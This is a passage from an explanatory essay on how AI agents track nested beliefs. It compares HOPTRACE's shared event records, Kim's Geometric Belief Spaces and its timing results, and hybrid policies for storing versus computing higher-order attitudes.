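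The model also has to return a complete new memory at every update, including the old facts that still matter. That keeps the memory compact, but if the model leaves out the fact that Ann last saw the key in the drawer, later updates can't restore it from the memory alone.

### One record for many questions

HOPTRACE, a method for language models by You and colleagues, answers every question from one set of event records. With 1,000 records about the key, a fourth-order question takes four searches and at most 4,000 checks, which is trivial for a computer. The slow step is reading the story. HOPTRACE took between 4 and 217 seconds per story, so it could be slow for a live conversation.

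A shared record also keeps answers consistent. If the language model wrongly records that Ann missed the move, the mistake affects every answer that depends on the record, but somebody can find and correct it in one place. If the model reads the text separately for each question, each answer could be wrong for a different reason.

HOPTRACE still precomputes some of the nesting, however. Before anyone asks a question, the model has to work out who was aware of whom so that it can put the arrow from Ann to Ben in the record of his move. It does the short steps in advance and postpones the long chains. This division is probably right, because the short steps can usually be determined directly from the scene, and a few of them are enough to answer many questions.

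The records don't represent degrees of belief. You and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't yet cover uncertainty, partial trust or beliefs inferred from indirect cues. Ann's umbrella is an indirect cue, and it supports only the conclusion that she *probably* saw the move. Ben would also have to change the record of an earlier event that he thought he understood, which is harder than adding a new record at the end.

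### Replacing recursion with geometry

Kim (2026), in the *ToM4AI 2026* workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, proposes avoiding the recursion altogether. The method, Geometric Belief Spaces, gives each agent a probability distribution over possible states of the world and represents all the agents' distributions together as one point in a low-dimensional space. The point moves as beliefs change. At each step, agents adjust their beliefs to fit their own observations and to agree more closely with a few neighbours whose beliefs are similar. The update also preserves some diversity of beliefs.

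Kim measured the time for one update with 5 to 40 agents. The geometric method's time grew roughly as *n*^0.95, where *n* is the number of agents, compared with *n*^1.80 for a program with two levels of recursive belief. Doubling the number of agents therefore nearly doubles the time for the geometric method and multiplies it by about 3.5 for the recursive program. With 40 agents, the geometric method took 1.19 milliseconds and was 17 times faster than the recursive program. Kim expects that comparing every pair of agents will eventually take most of the time, so the near-linear growth may not continue in much larger groups.

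The other results are mixed. In a search task with 15 agents, the geometric method succeeded in eight of ten episodes and the recursive program in seven of ten, a difference of only one episode. Averaging all the agents' beliefs also succeeded 80% of the time and took less computation.

The geometric method did much better than simple averaging when 40% of the observations were deliberately misleading. On average, 95% of its agents chose the right option, compared with 76% for simple averaging. But when Kim removed the part that gives less weight to unusual observations, the geometric method also fell to 76%. The gain may therefore come from that weighting, which a designer could add to simple averaging too, and not from the geometry. Kim reports no result for the recursive program on this task.

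The method gives up nesting by representing only first-order beliefs. Kim leaves the extension to higher orders as an open question. At the end of the key story, Ann and Ben both believe the key is on the shelf, so their distributions would be the same. The method could not represent Ben's mistake about Ann, which allows her to fool him. It addresses the difficulty of having many agents, whereas the count of 425 chains comes from having both several agents and several orders.

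### When each policy makes sense

Storing nested attitudes in advance suits small, closed tasks where the same few questions recur and need immediate answers. Two robots carrying a table through a door might need to know only whether each has seen the step and whether each knows that the other has. Each robot can store these few entries beforehand so that it doesn't have to work them out while moving through the door. Storage also suits any belief that would be dangerous to get wrong, provided the program rechecks it after each relevant event.

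Building nested attitudes on demand suits an agent that meets many people, hears about many subjects and gets few questions about any of them. For example, an assistant serving an office of 200 people has no reason to work out in advance what each person thinks each of the others thinks about the printer. The agent does need a reliable history and enough time to work out an answer from it when somebody asks.

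For most agents, a mixture seems best. They can keep one record of events, store the first- and second-order attitudes that their current plans depend on, and build deeper ones when they need them to answer a question or when somebody does something that doesn't fit the stored model. If the other agent may be lying, the program can't know in advance how many orders it will need. Relying on a store of any practical fixed depth is then risky, and the program should discard other data before the history of who saw and heard what.
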